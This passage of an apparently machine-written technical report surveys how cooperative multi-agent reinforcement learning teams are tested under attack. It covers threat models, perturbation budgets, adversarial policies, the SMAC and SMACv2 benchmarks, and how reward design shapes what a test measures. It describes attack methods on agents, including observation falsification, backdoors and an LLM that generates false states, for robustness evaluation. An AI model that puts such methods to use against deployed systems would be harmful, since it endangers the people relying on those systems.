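# Simulated Multi-Agent Environments for Testing Learned Team Behaviour Under Attack

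## What is tested when a learned team is attacked?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a reward. An agent may be a robot, a traffic signal, a character in a combat game or a controller on a power grid. In cooperative MARL, all agents receive the same reward. Engineers train such teams mostly in simulators because learning involves many failures, and simulated failures do no physical damage. A simulator also lets a tester attack the trained team, for instance by feeding one drone false positions, and measure how much reward the team loses. How closely this loss matches the loss on hardware depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the physical system.

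### A team that learns to gather

In an invented task, four robots start at random places in a hall ten metres square and must gather anywhere in it. Each robot senses the walls and any teammate within four metres. At every time step, the simulator gives the team a reward of 1 if every robot is within half a metre of the others, and 0 otherwise. At first the robots move at random and earn almost no reward. When a series of moves happens to bring them together, the training algorithm adjusts their neural networks to make those moves more likely in similar situations. After many thousands of episodes (complete runs of the task), the robots find each other quickly. Nobody has told them how to do this, and they may have learned to follow the nearest teammate or to meet at the north wall, since either habit can earn the reward.

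*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related task in which simulated quadrotors (small four-rotor drones) must all reach the same goal position without colliding.

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it part by part. In the gathering task the parts are:

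- **Agents** $\mathbb{I}$: the four robots.
- **States** $\mathbb{S}$: the complete true situation, here the positions of all four robots. No robot sees it whole.
- **Actions** $\mathbb{A}_i$: the moves open to robot $i$, such as a step in one of four directions or a pause. One move from each robot makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- **Transitions** $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$: the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. Wheels slip, so the same moves need not always end in the same place.
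- **Shared reward** $R(s,\mathbf{a})$: the single number that the whole team receives.
- **Observations** $\mathbb{O}_i$: the readings that robot $i$'s sensor can return. The function $O$ gives the probability of each set of readings, given the moves just made and the state that resulted.
- **Horizon** $\mathcal{H}$ and **discount** $\gamma$: the number of steps in an episode, and a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

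A policy is the learned rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. Since a single sensor reading may leave out a teammate who was in view a moment ago, the rule usually works from a history of observations, and often of the agent's own past actions too. The policies of all the agents together form the joint policy, $\pi$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted, and training tries to make its expected value as large as possible:

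$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Finding the best joint policy by exhaustive search is infeasible even for toy problems. By Amato's count, an agent with two observations, two actions and five time steps has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has $2^{62}$, more than four billion billion. Learning algorithms therefore produce a policy that did well in the situations sampled during training. Nobody can list what it will do in all the others, so the practical way to find out more is to attack it and observe how it behaves.

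The team also has more information during training than after deployment. In centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato describes as the most common approach, agents may share information while learning but act on their own observations once deployed. During training, the simulator can reveal the full state and every agent's policy. Many methods use this information to train a critic, a second network that guides each agent's learning by estimating how well the team is doing. The critic is needed only for training, so the deployed robots run without it. If someone then tampers with robot 3's sensor, robot 3 can't check the reading against the full state.

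### Why one bad member can mislead the others

Game theory has a name for what each robot has learned. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, define a best response as a policy $\pi_i^{\star}$ that does at least as well for agent $i$ as any alternative $\pi_i'$, given the policies $\pi_{-i}$ of everyone else:

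$$Q_i(\pi_i^{\star}, \pi_{-i}) \geq Q_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } \pi_i'$$

Here $Q_i$ is the agent's expected gain. Cooperative training pushes each agent towards a best response to teammates who cooperate, as they do in training. The inequality holds for those teammates, but it may not hold if one of them starts to behave differently.

Suppose an attacker shifts robot 3's readings so that its teammates always appear one metre east of their true positions. Robot 3 drives to a point one metre east of the group. The other three have working sensors and unaltered policies, but they have learned to move close to a teammate, so they move east as well. Robot 3 still sees them one metre too far east, so it keeps moving. The four do not count as gathered at any point before they reach the wall.

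*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mechanism in general terms: misleading one agent can disorient the rest because the agents' actions depend on one another. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) emphasises the loss of agreement between agents. In its example, from a benchmark built on the combat game StarCraft II, trained units often fire together at the weakest enemy to remove it quickly. If small changes to the units' observations make them disagree about which enemy is weakest, they fire at different targets.

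An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021), argued that cooperation creates its own vulnerabilities, even among agents with no explicit communication channel. The best-response argument makes that plausible, but the size of the effect must vary with the task. Four robots that each sweep their own corner of a hall would probably lose little more than one robot's share of the work if one were attacked.

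Yuan and colleagues also define a more cautious policy, the maxmin policy, which does as well as possible against the most harmful behaviour of all the other agents. In its pure form, this ideal is useless in the gathering task because three hostile robots can stay apart, so every policy for the fourth earns zero and ties for best. A test must therefore limit the attacker before its result can separate a good team from a bad one.

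### The threat model

Those limits make up the threat model, which is defined by four choices: what the attacker can change, what it knows, how many agents it can reach, and when it can act. Below, a victim is an agent whose policy is fixed and which the attack tries to mislead.

| Target | What the attacker does | In the gathering task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Alters what a victim sees | Shifts the teammates' positions in one robot's readings |
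| Message | Alters or forges communication between agents | Announces a false meeting place in a teammate's name |
| Action | Replaces a victim's moves, or controls an agent outright | Drives one robot away from the group |
| Environment | Changes the conditions of the task | Makes the floor slippery or adds pillars |

Message attacks only work if agents communicate, and Li, Guo and colleagues point out that many mainstream algorithms assume they do not. The action row includes the adversarial policy, which is trained to make other agents fail through ordinary, permitted actions. An attacker might enter its own robot or hijack one of the four, but the remaining three face the same problem either way.

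The attacker freezes the team's policies, so it can treat the team as part of the environment. It then puts its own agent into the simulator, rewards that agent whenever the team does badly, and trains it with an ordinary learning algorithm. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) includes the proposition that a most harmful adversary exists for any fixed team policy. But a training run may not find that adversary, so a failed attack is fairly weak evidence that the team is safe.

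**The perturbation budget** is the limit on how much, or how often, an attacker may change an observation, message or action. For observations the usual form is

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_{\infty} \leq \epsilon$$

where $o_i$ is the true observation, $\delta_i$ the change and $\epsilon$ the budget. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single entry. If positions run from 0 to 1 across the ten-metre hall, then $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows an error of one metre in each coordinate, exactly what the attack on robot 3 needed.

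To attack actions, Li, Mao and colleagues mix a hostile policy $\hat{\pi}$ into the victim's own policy $\pi$, as $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$. The same $\epsilon = 0.1$ then means that the hostile policy chooses about one move in ten. Because a metre of sensor error and a tenth of all moves are different quantities, a larger loss of reward under one attack does not by itself show whether observations or actions are the team's greater weakness.

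**Knowledge** divides attacks into white-box and black-box, with and without access to the victim's model parameters. A white-box attacker can compute which small change to the input most reduces the probability of the victim's best action $a_i^*$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \pi(a_i^* \mid o_i + \delta_i)$$

Most attackers without access to a policy's parameters train a substitute, either on the same task or on recorded pairs of observations and actions, and use it to compute the change to the input. This works because an input that fools one policy often fools another trained for the same task. Andam and colleagues consider attackers with even less access. One reads and alters observations but never learns the actions, much like someone who intercepts network traffic. Another can only add changes blindly, which resembles GPS spoofing. Even the blind attacker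 knows how many agents there are and the size and range of their observations, and the paper does not address how it became able to inject changes.

Li, Guo and colleagues object to assuming that last power. For a self-driving car, they argue, an attacker could hardly obtain the network's weights or rewrite the camera image at every instant, whereas anyone can drive another car nearby. Their attack therefore works through a hostile participant and doesn't need the victim's parameters, but it assumes that the attacker has access to the full state and its own reward signal while training in a simulator. The term "black-box" thus covers attackers of very different strength, depending on what else they have access to.

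**The number of agents attacked** is often traded off against the strength of the attack. Li, Mao and colleagues give the attacker a budget of 0.1 when it attacks every agent and 0.2 when it attacks only one. The *Byzantine Robust* paper (a Byzantine component is one that may misbehave in any way) assumes one hostile agent per episode, chosen at the start and kept to the end, with no limit on its actions. An attacker may also prefer to target only a few agents because, as Andam and colleagues mention, this lowers the risk of detection.

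**Timing** separates attacks during training from attacks after deployment. Poisoning disrupts training so that the agents perform badly. A backdoor attack also happens during training, but it makes agents carry out the attacker's chosen actions when a trigger appears. Andam and colleagues write that attackers cannot always access training and that teams are arguably more exposed once deployed. The rest of this report mainly covers attacks after deployment. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) used such an attack in StarCraft II for what they called the first robustness analysis of cooperative teams. The attack first learned which harmful actions to induce, then computed the changes to the observations that would induce them.

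### Robustness and resilience

A tester still has to decide what to measure. Robustness is how well a team performs while a disturbance is present. Resilience is how well it performs from a disturbed state after the disturbance has ended. Li, Mao and colleagues complain that work on MARL often uses the two words interchangeably, and they illustrate the difference with a city's power grid. Robustness is what keeps the grid running through sensor noise, or keeps part of it running through an earthquake; resilience is what brings it back after the blackout. Let $G(\pi, s, u)$ stand for the expected discounted return of a fixed joint policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ while disturbance $u$ acts on the team. In this shorthand, their formula for robustness is

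$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[\,G(\pi, s_0, u)\,\big]$$

The disturbance $u$ comes from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible disturbances, the episode starts from an ordinary state $s_0$, and $u$ stays in force while the team acts. For resilience the formula becomes

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[\,G(\pi, s_u, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

The team now starts from $s_u$, the state in which the disturbance left it at time $t_u$, and only rewards from then on count. In $G$, $\varnothing$ replaces $u$, which means that nothing disturbs the team any more. In the experiments, a new episode begins at that point.

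Both formulas give a return, which should be compared with the return from a clean run. Suppose two gathering teams each earn 10 in a clean run. Team A earns 8 under lasting disturbance but only 3 when restarted from a disturbed state. Team B earns 3 under lasting disturbance and 9 when restarted from a disturbed state.

| | Clean | Under lasting disturbance | Restarted from a disturbed state |
|---|---|---|---|
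| Team A | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Team B | 10 | 3 | 9 |

Team A is robust but not very resilient, and team B is the reverse. Which one to deploy depends on how long attacks last. If a share $p$ of episodes runs under attack and the rest begin in the aftermath of one, team A averages $3 + 5p$ and team B averages $9 - 6p$. These averages are equal at $p = 6/11$, or about 55 per cent. Team B has the higher plain average of the two scores (6 against 5.5), but it would be the wrong choice for a site where jamming never stops.

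Both formulas average over $\mathcal{U}$, so a team can score well and still collapse under one rare disturbance in the set. A worst-case search instead looks for the most damaging disturbance. The resilience score also depends on where the disturbance leaves the team. If one policy ends an attack with its robots scattered to the corners and another ends it with them still close together, part of the gap between their scores comes from these different starting positions.

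A learned team can also struggle from a start that looks easy. In one quadrotor test by Li, Mao and colleagues, two drones reached their shared goal among extra obstacles with only minor collisions. When they were restarted close to the goal without the disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle.

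## Which simulators are used, and what can each one test?

The drone was able to overshoot its goal only because its simulator models momentum. The same fault would never appear on a grid where agents move one square at a time. A simulator also limits which attacks researchers can test. For example, they can't train a rival team in a task that has no opposing side.

### Battles in StarCraft II

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is perhaps the most popular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for cooperative MARL. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* because most papers relied on one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players normally gather resources and build armies, but SMAC keeps only the battles. Each learning agent controls one soldier (a "unit"), the game's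 scripted AI controls the enemy army, and the team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out.

The 14 scenarios range from two agents against a single fixed defence to 27 marines against 30. A living agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a chosen enemy within range, while a dead agent can only do nothing. There are therefore six actions plus one for each enemy, giving a total of 7 to 70 depending on the scenario. An agent sees the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of other units up to nine map units away.

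In this design, an agent can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one, as Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker sets a teammate's entries in the agent's observation to zero, the agent therefore receives an input that also occurs in ordinary play. The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) splits the team into two groups and sets to zero the entries in one group's observations that carry the most information about the other group. In an eight-agent StarCraft II example, it sets 35 of one agent's entries to zero, five for each teammate.

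SMAC also disables automatic return fire for the learning team, but not for the enemy. A unit that cannot see its attacker may stand there without firing back, so part of the damage from an observation attack may come from this setting.

### Fixed battles and a scripted enemy

Each SMAC scenario has the same unit types and starting positions in every episode, so a team can memorise a winning sequence of moves. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested for this by training "blind" policies, whose only inputs were the agent's identity number and the time step. One of the training algorithms was MAPPO, which uses a central critic to improve each agent's policy. Its blind team did as well as a team with normal observations on at least four scenarios. The blind approach failed entirely on only four of the 14 scenarios.

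A second experiment used QMIX, an algorithm that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the whole team. Ellis and colleagues could still predict QMIX's team value from the time step when every observation was hidden. The error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15 per cent.

This is a serious problem for robustness tests, because a blind team has no observations to corrupt and is therefore immune to every observation attack. If a memorised sequence of actions can win a scenario, a defence could earn a high robustness score there by teaching agents to ignore their observations. The evidence here doesn't show that any published defence does this, but a good score on such a scenario can't rule it out.

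SMACv2 removes the fixed script by drawing new unit types and starting positions for each episode. The enemies start by either mirroring the team's positions or surrounding it. Most unit types have their real sight and attack ranges from the game. In the five-a-side battle between Terran armies (one of the game's three factions), each unit has a 45 per cent chance of being a marine, a 45 per cent chance of being a marauder and a 10 per cent chance of being a medivac, which heals and cannot shoot. If the draws are independent, about 41 per cent of battles include at least one medivac. The blind policy that Ellis and colleagues trained on SMACv2 learned no good strategy on any map.

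*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses that Terran battle, describes SMACv2's randomness as creating a shift between training and testing. That seems to overstate the difference, since Ellis and colleagues draw the units for each new battle with the same probabilities in both. A tester who wants an unfamiliar environment has to change those probabilities, which is easy to do in the software.

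Ellis and colleagues also offer a harder variant in which agents miss information that their teammates have. The first agent to spot an enemy keeps seeing it, while every other agent has a probability $p$ of ever seeing that enemy. QMIX and MAPPO both struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p = 0$, but came close to solving some of the maps at $p = 1$. The hiding follows a fixed rule and isn't timed to do the most harm, so it is a useful baseline for a deliberate attack that hides enemies.

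This variant of SMAC had to omit the list of currently available actions that ordinary SMAC gives each agent at every step. The list reveals which enemies are within shooting range. If an attacker falsifies only the observation, the list remains accurate, so some observation attacks on SMAC probably look weaker than they would on a robot without such a list.

The enemy in SMACv2 is still the game's scripted AI. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets learned teams fight each other in a StarCraft II battle arena, SC2BA, which has two modes. In paired mode, both teams keep learning. In mixed mode, one team learns against an opponent drawn at random each episode from eight previously trained teams and the scripted AI, all of which are frozen. The arena places matched armies symmetrically and mirrors the view, so neither side gains from its position.

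The leading algorithm was different against the new opponents. Against the scripted AI in 2019, QMIX had the highest win rate overall and led on up to eight scenarios, while COMA, which trains policies with a central critic, was far behind. In SC2BA's paired mode, the leader was DOP, which, like COMA, trains policies directly. DOP came first in four of the seven symmetric scenarios for most of the training, and QMIX in two. DOP's lead was clearest with 25 marines on each side and in one battle between mixed armies, but QMIX matched it in some of the smaller battles.

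But DOP was not in the 2019 comparison, so its first place may have nothing to do with the change of opponent. The order of the algorithms tested in both studies looks much the same, with QMIX and VDN (a simpler method that adds up the agents' values) near the top and COMA at the bottom, so there is little evidence that changing the opponent changed the ranking.

Many algorithms win almost every battle against the scripted AI, but in paired mode their win rates fell, their results fluctuated, and none dominated every scenario. Part of the fall is unavoidable when the same eight algorithms play each other, because one side's win is the other's loss, so their average win rate cannot be much above 50 per cent.

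A more informative experiment pitted teams trained in the arena against teams trained only on the scripted AI, and the arena teams won more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that team size matters greatly. Five marines lost almost every battle against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm, no matter which algorithm controlled the five. An attack test on the smaller team would be pointless because it rarely wins even without an attack.

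The rival teams in SC2BA learn to win a game against an opponent that is usually learning too, so they are not attackers under the threat model. The software lets a user choose a trained model for each side. A tester could freeze one team and keep training the other against it to produce an adversarial policy, but the published experiments do not include this.

### Particles, grids, robot bodies and roads

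**Multi-Agent Particle Environments** are small tasks in which discs move on a plane. In one of them, a "speaker" knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a "listener" can move but does not know the target. This is about the cleanest available test of a message attack, because falsifying the speaker's signal sends the listener to the wrong place. Ellis and colleagues describe the tasks as simple, and success in them is weak evidence of how a team would perform if it also had to balance, steer or avoid walls.

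In **Level-Based Foraging**, agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and each food item has a level, and one or more agents can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A tester can set the levels so that each agent works alone or so that every item needs the whole team. This makes the simulator useful for testing whether an attack on one agent does more harm when the others depend on it, as the gathering example suggested.

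In the **Multi-Robot Warehouse**, robots fetch requested shelves and deliver them along narrow aisles. They mostly work separately, but a hostile robot can hold up the others by parking in an aisle, which the rules permit. Li, Zhang and colleagues credit both grid tasks to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), which also covers five SMAC scenarios.

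**Multi-Agent MuJoCo** simulates a jointed robot in a physics engine and divides control of it among several agents. In one version of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, two agents control three joints each. A stiff or jammed leg is an obvious disturbance to test. Because the agents share one body, each agent's movements immediately affect the others and no agent can move away from the rest, so results may not carry over to separate robots.

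**Google Research Football** simulates matches against scripted bots, with up to eleven players a side. Ellis and colleagues note that it is complex and random but lets every agent see the full state, which makes coordination easier. It is better for testing adversarial policies than missing information, because a tester can replace the bots with players trained to exploit the team.

**Highway-env** simulates cars on simplified roads, with surrounding traffic that follows fixed driving rules. It suits tests of how self-driving cars respond to a hostile vehicle nearby, the threat that Li, Guo and colleagues consider realistic. Its simple vehicle dynamics leave out much of what happens when a real car brakes hard on a wet road.

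### Simulators based on real robots and real data

Li, Mao and colleagues use four simulators, which they call "real-world environments". Two imitate existing robots, and the paper describes the other two as built from real-world data.

The first contains two Shadow Hands, simulated copies of a human-like robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). They push blocks, turn a cup or throw an object from one hand to the other, in episodes of about 80 steps. The second simulates swarms of quadrotors with realistic flight physics, in episodes of about 1,600 steps. In one of its tasks, two groups have to exchange places without crashing into each other, and they do not fight even though the task is called "swarm versus swarm".

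According to Li, Mao and colleagues, policies trained in these two simulators can transfer directly to physical robots with the same dynamics, though their study tested the policies in simulation. A worn motor or a gust of wind changes a robot's dynamics, so a policy may not transfer as well in practice.

The traffic setting runs on SUMO, a road-traffic simulator, and has four tasks, of which the study used three. In one, 25 agents control the signals on a synthetic five-by-five grid of streets and exchange messages with neighbouring junctions. In the other two, vehicles in a line of about eight adjust their speed to the one in front. The study left out the fourth task, a model of 28 junctions in Monaco, because its agents differ in what they observe and which actions they can take. That was the only task on a real city's roads, so "real-world" is a poor description of the traffic results.

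The voltage setting fits the name better because its three networks use public data. Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage in a local grid beyond safe limits. Each agent controls the inverter that connects one panel to the grid, and adjusts its reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage. The networks have 6, 22 and 38 agents. Some points in a network have no inverter, and the voltage at any point depends on power everywhere in the network. Each agent observes only its own zone, so one misled agent can cause problems for others that cannot observe it.

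The table compares all thirteen settings. "Action" includes adversarial policies, and the last column lists the omissions that matter most for an attack test.

| Simulator | Agents | What each agent observes | Actions | Opponent | Attacks that fit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 2–27 | Units within a fixed range | 7–70 choices | Scripted | Observation, action | Varied starts, built-in messages |
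| SMACv2 | 5–20 | Units within range, which varies by type | Choices, e.g. 11 | Scripted | Observation, action, environment | Built-in messages, an opponent that learns |
| SC2BA | 3–25 a side | As in SMAC | Choices | Learned team | Observation, action | Built-in messages, physical sensors |
| Particle Environments | Usually 2–6 | Positions, sometimes messages | Movement, signals | In some tasks | Observation, message, action | Realistic physics |
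| Level-Based Foraging | Set by tester | Nearby agents and food | 6 choices | None | Observation, action | Physics, messages |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | Set by tester | Nearby squares | 5 choices | None | Observation, action | Momentum, sensor noise |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 2 or more | Joint positions and speeds | Continuous forces | None | Observation, action, environment | Separate bodies |
| Google Research Football | Up to 11 a side | Full state | 19 choices | Scripted | Observation, action | Hidden information |
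| Highway-env | Set by tester | Nearby vehicles | Usually 5 choices | Rule-based traffic | Observation, action, environment | Detailed vehicle dynamics |
| Dexterous hands | 2 hands | Hands and object | Continuous | None | Observation, action, environment | Wear, hardware faults |
| Quadrotor swarms | One per drone | Own flight, goal, neighbours | Continuous | None | Observation, action, environment | Radio links, hardware faults |
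| Traffic (SUMO) | 25 signals or about 8 vehicles | Local traffic, neighbours' messages | Choices | None | All four | Real streets, in the tasks tested |
| Voltage control | 6, 22 or 38 | Own zone | Continuous | None | Observation, action, environment | The operator's other controls |

### How a disturbance gets into the simulator

In an ordinary run the simulator passes observations to the policies, the policies return actions, and the simulator computes the next state. A tester can insert a small function at any of these points without rewriting the policy or the simulator. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) organise their benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*, around three such functions, which they call disruptors. For a single agent, one time step runs as follows:

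1. The observation disruptor replaces the true state with a false one, $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$.
2. The policy chooses an action from what it was given, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$.
3. The action disruptor replaces that action, $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$.
4. The simulator computes the next state from the true state and the altered action, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde{a}_t)$.

The environment disruptor acts on the last step by changing $P$, for instance by altering gravity, wind or the length of a robot's leg. The observation disruptor can also falsify the reward, but this affects an agent only while it is learning, because a deployed policy does not use the reward.

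Lee, Kang and colleagues prove that if an attack on observations and actions follows a fixed rule, the team and its attacker together are equivalent to an ordinary Dec-POMDP with different dynamics, meaning that every joint policy has the same expected return in both. A developer can therefore train a team under such an attack with an unmodified learning algorithm. The equivalence does not cover an attacker that keeps learning, because the dynamics would then change during training.

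Disruptors in *Robust Gymnasium* can add random noise, search for harmful changes, or alter the robot's body or surroundings. They can act at every step, at intervals or only in some episodes, and during training, testing or both. One option uses a large language model, which receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state as the disturbance. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, this reduced performance more than uniform random noise from the same range.

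That robot was a single agent, though, and only one of the benchmark's eleven task sets is labelled multi-agent. That set, Multi-Agent MuJoCo, contains twelve of the benchmark's more than 60 tasks. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms on its two-agent HalfCheetah task, and performance fell under disturbed observations, actions and rewards. But the disturbances were present during training as well as testing, so the experiment measures how well a team learns under disturbance, not how a trained team copes with an attack it did not encounter in training.

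Li, Mao and colleagues released code, adv_marl_benchmark, that is closer to the second question. It trains a team without disturbance, freezes the policies and then applies 13 disturbances one at a time. Six alter observations, six alter actions and one alters the environment. The observation and action attacks come in random, greedy and learned versions, and each version can target one agent or all of them. The code scores robustness and resilience for each disturbance. Users can connect their own algorithms and simulators through a common interface.

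None of the 13 targets messages as a separate channel, even though the traffic agents exchange them. The environment test runs 50 episodes with parameters drawn from set ranges and reports the worst result. Many of these parameters are physical, such as solar output between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal level, or larger obstacles for the drones. Others change the scoring, including the reward for a collision and the weight on rotating an object correctly. If the penalty for a crash rises, a team's return can fall even though it flies the same way, so a poor result may reflect stricter scoring as much as a fragile team.

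### The pull of StarCraft II

StarCraft II recurs in attack papers. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues attacked teams in it in 2020, Andam and colleagues took their example of disrupted focus fire from it in 2025, and Lee, Kang and colleagues use it to illustrate their 2026 attack. Three papers are too few to show how common this choice is, but Ellis and colleagues cite a survey of MARL papers at leading conferences which found that testing on a single benchmark was the most common practice. They recommend using several.

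A shared benchmark makes attacks easier to compare, but relying on SMAC, which is based on StarCraft II, leaves large gaps. StarCraft II units have no message channel unless the algorithm adds one, so message attacks get little attention. SMAC agents choose from a list of moves, whereas a drone or an inverter sets a continuous quantity, such as force or power, and can fail through a small error in it. Most SMAC battles involve such tight coordination that they are a poor test of teams whose members work mostly on their own.

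Recovery is even harder to study there. A unit that dies during an attack stays dead, so a team that restarts from the state the attack left behind may lose because it is outnumbered, however well its survivors play. A traffic network or a power grid keeps all its signals or inverters after a false reading has passed, so it allows a much fairer test of resilience.

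## How do reward structures shape what a test can show?

In an attack test, the team learns from the simulator's reward, and the tester then usually measures the damage with the same reward. Andam and colleagues observe that most studies of attacks on MARL, including their own, evaluate an attack mainly by the return, so harm that the reward leaves out tends to go unmeasured. How much the reward leaves out depends on whether the agents share one reward or each have their own, and on whether the simulator counts safety violations separately. The attacker usually has an objective too, and this affects which weaknesses the test finds.

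### Scoring a battle in StarCraft II

SMAC offers two versions of a shared team reward, and the sparse version gives +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. A team that wins a share $w$ of its battles has an average return of $2w - 1$, so return and win rate can each be calculated from the other. But a beginner team that loses every battle has nothing to learn from, because it receives −1 whatever it tries.

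The default is a shaped reward, which gives points for damaging and killing enemies, and a bonus for winning. Samvelyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use it in every scenario so that comparisons are fair, although users can change the exact amounts in the software. The calculation below assumes the values commonly quoted as the defaults: one point for each point of health or shield removed, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. The software then rescales the total so that the maximum is 20.

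In the scenario called 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical army. A Stalker has 80 points of health and 80 of shield, and a Zealot has 100 and 50. The raw maximum is therefore

$$2(80+80) + 3(100+50) + 5 \times 10 + 200 = 1020$$

and each raw point adds $20/1020$, or about 0.02, to the return.

| What the team does | Raw points | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lands a hit | 0 | 0 | Defeat |
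| Kills both Stalkers and one Zealot | 500 | 9.8 | Defeat |
| Kills four enemies and leaves the fifth with one point of health | 809 | 15.9 | Defeat |
| Kills all five | 1020 | 20 | Win |

A team that kills both Stalkers and one Zealot in every battle never wins, yet its return is 9.8, or 49 per cent of the maximum, as the table shows. Another team might win half its battles and never land a hit in the others, for an average return of 10. The two returns are almost equal, but the win rates are 0 and 50 per cent. If an attack reduced a team from winning every battle to a return of 9.8 like the first team's, a paper could truthfully report either that the team lost about half its return or that it lost every battle.

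The shaped reward also has no term for the team's own casualties. A win with one survivor scores as much as a win with five, so an attack could get four of the five agents killed without changing the return or the win rate. A tester who cares about losses has to record the number of survivors separately.

The maximum reward of 20 is only approximate, because Stalkers and Zealots regain their shields after a while without taking damage, and damaging a restored shield earns points again. A team that damages an enemy, retreats and comes back could therefore collect extra reward without getting any closer to winning.

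DI-engine, an open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning, scores the same battle differently. Its documentation describes a version that gives 20 points for a kill and 200 for a win, and subtracts the damage the team takes. If the whole team dies after killing both Stalkers and one Zealot, it earns 530 points for its kills and the damage it dealt but loses 770 for its own health and shields, for a total of −240. Returns from the two versions can't be compared.

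Samvelyan and colleagues use the win rate as their main measure. It seems the better main measure for an attack test too, with the return reported beside it to show whether the defeats were narrow. But the win rate is fairly coarse, because they run 32 test battles at a time and each one changes it by about three percentage points.

### When the task needs every agent

Level-Based Foraging also uses a shared reward, which agents receive only when they collect food. In the variants that Andam and colleagues call highly cooperative, every agent must act on an item at the same time. Under attack, returns fell to very low values sooner in these variants than in the ordinary ones.

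A team that eventually collects all the food earns the same undiscounted return whether it takes 15 steps or 30, so the return is a poor measure of delay. Andam and colleagues therefore also measured how much longer episodes became under an attack that alters observations. The table gives the increases at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Grid and view | Ordinary task | Every agent needed |
|---|---|---|
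| 8×8, whole grid visible | 52% | 104% |
| 8×8, two squares visible | 32% | 139% |
| 10×10, whole grid visible | 12% | 23% |
| 10×10, two squares visible | 14% | 66% |

In all four pairs, the increase was at least about twice as large when the task needed every agent. At the largest budget, 0.75, the ordinary task had the larger increase on the fully visible 8×8 grid, with episodes becoming 286 per cent longer, compared with 227 per cent in the cooperative task. But the cooperative figure was exactly the same at a budget of 0.5, which suggests that those episodes were already reaching the time limit.

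In Multi-Agent MuJoCo's HalfCheetah task, the running robot earns reward at every step, mostly for its forward speed, with a small deduction for using large forces. If an attack on one agent leaves a leg limp, the robot may still move forward at half speed and keep roughly half its return. By contrast, in a foraging task that needs every agent, one agent that never arrives reduces the return to zero.

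These scores do not show that the MuJoCo team coordinates better, because its reward includes credit for partial success, unlike the foraging reward. A speed reward also does not depend on how the robot moves. HalfCheetah episodes do not end when the robot falls over, so a robot that slides forward on its back keeps earning reward.

### Rewards that set agents against each other

Some simulators reward each agent separately. In the Battle environment of MAgent2, a simulator for large groups, 81 agents fight another 81 on a grid. The Farama Foundation, which maintains it, notes that coordination is difficult because agents gain nothing from their neighbours' performance. The default settings give an agent 0.2 for attacking an opponent, but subtract 0.1 for every attack it makes and 0.1 when it dies. One successful attack therefore offsets the penalty for dying, and a teammate's death doesn't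 change the agent's reward. A tester who tracks only one agent's reward could miss an attack that kills all the teammates around it.

The conflict is sharper in a social dilemma, where each agent does better by leaving the work to others but all do badly if everyone does. Researchers call such rewards mixed-motive because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack framework on two social dilemmas and a related problem of trust.

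- **Escape Room:** a robot that leaves through a door earns 10, but the door opens only while $M$ of the $N$ robots pull a lever. Moving costs 1, so each robot would rather let the others go to the lever.
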